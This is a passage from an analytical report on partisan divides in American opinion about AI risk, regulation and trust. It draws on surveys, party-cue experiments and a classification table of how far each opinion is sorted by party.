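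A simple model separates the two influences. Take the share of Republicans who lack confidence in the government's regulation of AI, minus the share of Democrats. Suppose this difference has a lasting part, which reflects what each party's voters think of government regulation of AI, and a presidential part, which changes sign when the other party wins the White House:

2024: lasting part + presidential part = 70 − 54 = 16

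2026: lasting part − presidential part = 61 − 74 = −13

Adding the two equations and halving the result gives a lasting part of 1.5 points, and the presidential part is 14.5 points. In this model, almost the entire gap in both years came from who was president.

The model has two unknowns and two observations, so it would fit the data perfectly even if it were wrong. It also assumes that only the president's party changed, but Trump also revoked Biden's AI order, which gave Democrats who wanted regulation a good reason to lose confidence. The lasting part could therefore be larger than 1.5 points or favor the other party.

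For *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2024) has surveyed 11 Americans a day since April 2024 on whether they support further development of AI. The published results run to May 2026. On a scale from −3 to 3, average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30. Republican support passed Democratic support in December 2024, after Trump had won the election but before he took office, so Republicans can't have been reacting to the results of anything his new administration had done about AI. Jones suggests that people's support for powerful technologies may depend on how much power their party holds. However, the exact month of the crossing is uncertain because the survey has only about 330 respondents a month from all parties. The respondents also came from a website for paid surveys.

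Democrats and Republicans differ much more when a question names politicians. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump at regulating AI, and 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the survey's eight subjects. Even the situation in Venezuela produced a 74-point gap, so most respondents were probably just expressing a preference between Harris and Trump.

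Control of the presidency does not fully explain changes in voters' concern about AI. Democrats' concern about AI in daily life rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023, while a Democrat was president. ChatGPT came out in that period, and concern rose in every age group.

### AI at work

The parties can also differ because of who belongs to them. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), which uses a Gallup survey of workers, reports that 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans used AI frequently in their jobs in the first quarter of 2026.

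Most of the 5-point gap in AI use arose because Democrats are more likely to have the education and jobs that go with using AI. When Bloom and Makridis compared workers with the same level of education, the party difference was no longer statistically significant. When they also accounted for occupation and industry, Republicans used AI slightly more than Democrats in similar work.

The exception was whether workers expected AI to take their jobs. Democrats and Republicans showed no detectable difference through 2025, but a gap of 4.2 points had appeared by early 2026. Workers' education and occupations change slowly, so they can't easily explain a gap that opened within months. Bloom and Makridis suggest that partisans' beliefs may be starting to diverge faster than their working lives. Alternatively, AI may have improved quickly in the occupations where more Democrats work, giving them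 more reason to worry.

Annenberg's figures on jobs point to a wider difference. Among all adults, 37 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans were at least somewhat worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. More Republicans than Democrats were not working, and excluding non-workers in both parties widens the gap from 16 points to about 19. It is unclear how much of that gap would remain with the controls that Bloom and Makridis applied.

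### Experiments with party labels

An experiment could test whether hearing a party's position changes voters' views on AI risk, which polls can't show. It would describe the same frontier AI bill to everyone and randomly vary which party is said to support it. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on AI, although several come close.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested political messages that named no party. In late 2024 they randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or no statement. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Both statements had more effect on people who had started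 out with the opposite view of these technologies, so they tended to bring opinions closer together. Naming a party might well have the opposite effect. The statements were also about jobs and the economy, so their effects may not carry over to warnings of catastrophe.

Other experiments attach a party to something besides an AI policy:

- *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) told participants about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic or Republican candidates, and measured support for an immediate halt to powerful AI systems. This tests how people react to a party's misconduct, and does not tell them where the party stands on a halt. In one group of 1,477 participants, whose average rating of Republicans was a favorable 5.4 out of 7, 41 percent supported the halt.
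- *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), with 2,144 participants, found that a chatbot was 28 percent less persuasive when people had been warned that it was biased against their party. The party cue concerned the chatbot itself.

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports a January 2026 survey that named the leaders it quoted. Sixty percent of respondents agreed with a statement about AI from Pope Leo, and 44 percent agreed with one from Josh Hawley. Because the statements also differed in content, the 16-point difference could come from what was said or from who said it.

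The closest guide from another technology policy is *Preempting polarization*, an experiment on net neutrality with 851 Republicans. All of them learned that Republicans opposed the policy and Democrats supported it, and evaluated factual arguments for and against it. The only difference was whether they saw the arguments before or after the parties' positions. Those who saw the arguments first gave 46 percent more to a charity that campaigns for net neutrality, and the effect persisted in a follow-up several weeks later. But when the researchers repeated the main study, they found no effect on donations, so the result may not hold generally.

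If it does apply to AI, voters who are hearing arguments about catastrophe now, while the party lines are still unclear, may form opinions that resist later cues from their party.

A direct experiment would need about 6,300 people, compared with 5,119 in Pew's February 2026 survey. Levendusky found that clearer cues made people four to five percent more likely to follow their party. If about half of people support the bill, researchers would need roughly 1,570 people for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point effect, and they would need to test two versions separately in each party.

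### The readings

| Opinion | Reading, December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | *Not sorted* | 1-point gap on Pew's repeated question in 2025 |
| Catastrophic risk | *Not sorted* | 7-point gap, measured once |
| Regulation | *Partly sorted* | 24-point gap on the government's record, measured once |
| Trust | *Partly sorted* | 20-point gap on companies' attention to safety, measured once |

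Concern about AI would probably have counted as *partly sorted* in 2023, when Republicans were more worried than Democrats. It would return to that level, with Democrats more worried, if Annenberg repeated its question and again found a gap of at least 10 points.

We based our classification of regulation on a single question, and its wording encourages people to rate Trump. If we counted only questions about safeguards for advanced models, we would classify regulation as *not sorted*.

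Trust in the government would also be *not sorted* if it had its own row. Pew twice in a row found a partisan gap of more than 10 points, but the two gaps ran in opposite directions. Distrust of companies is more likely to be a lasting divide, because it grew while the companies' leaders became more open about the dangers. But it only just reaches the threshold, in a single poll by an advocacy group.

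Voters as a whole are *not sorted* by party on AI risk, judging by belief in catastrophic risk, the most direct measure. The evidence for this important sign is thin because the only figures broken down by party come from July 2025, more than a year before the AI companies called for a slowdown and the president dismissed their warnings.
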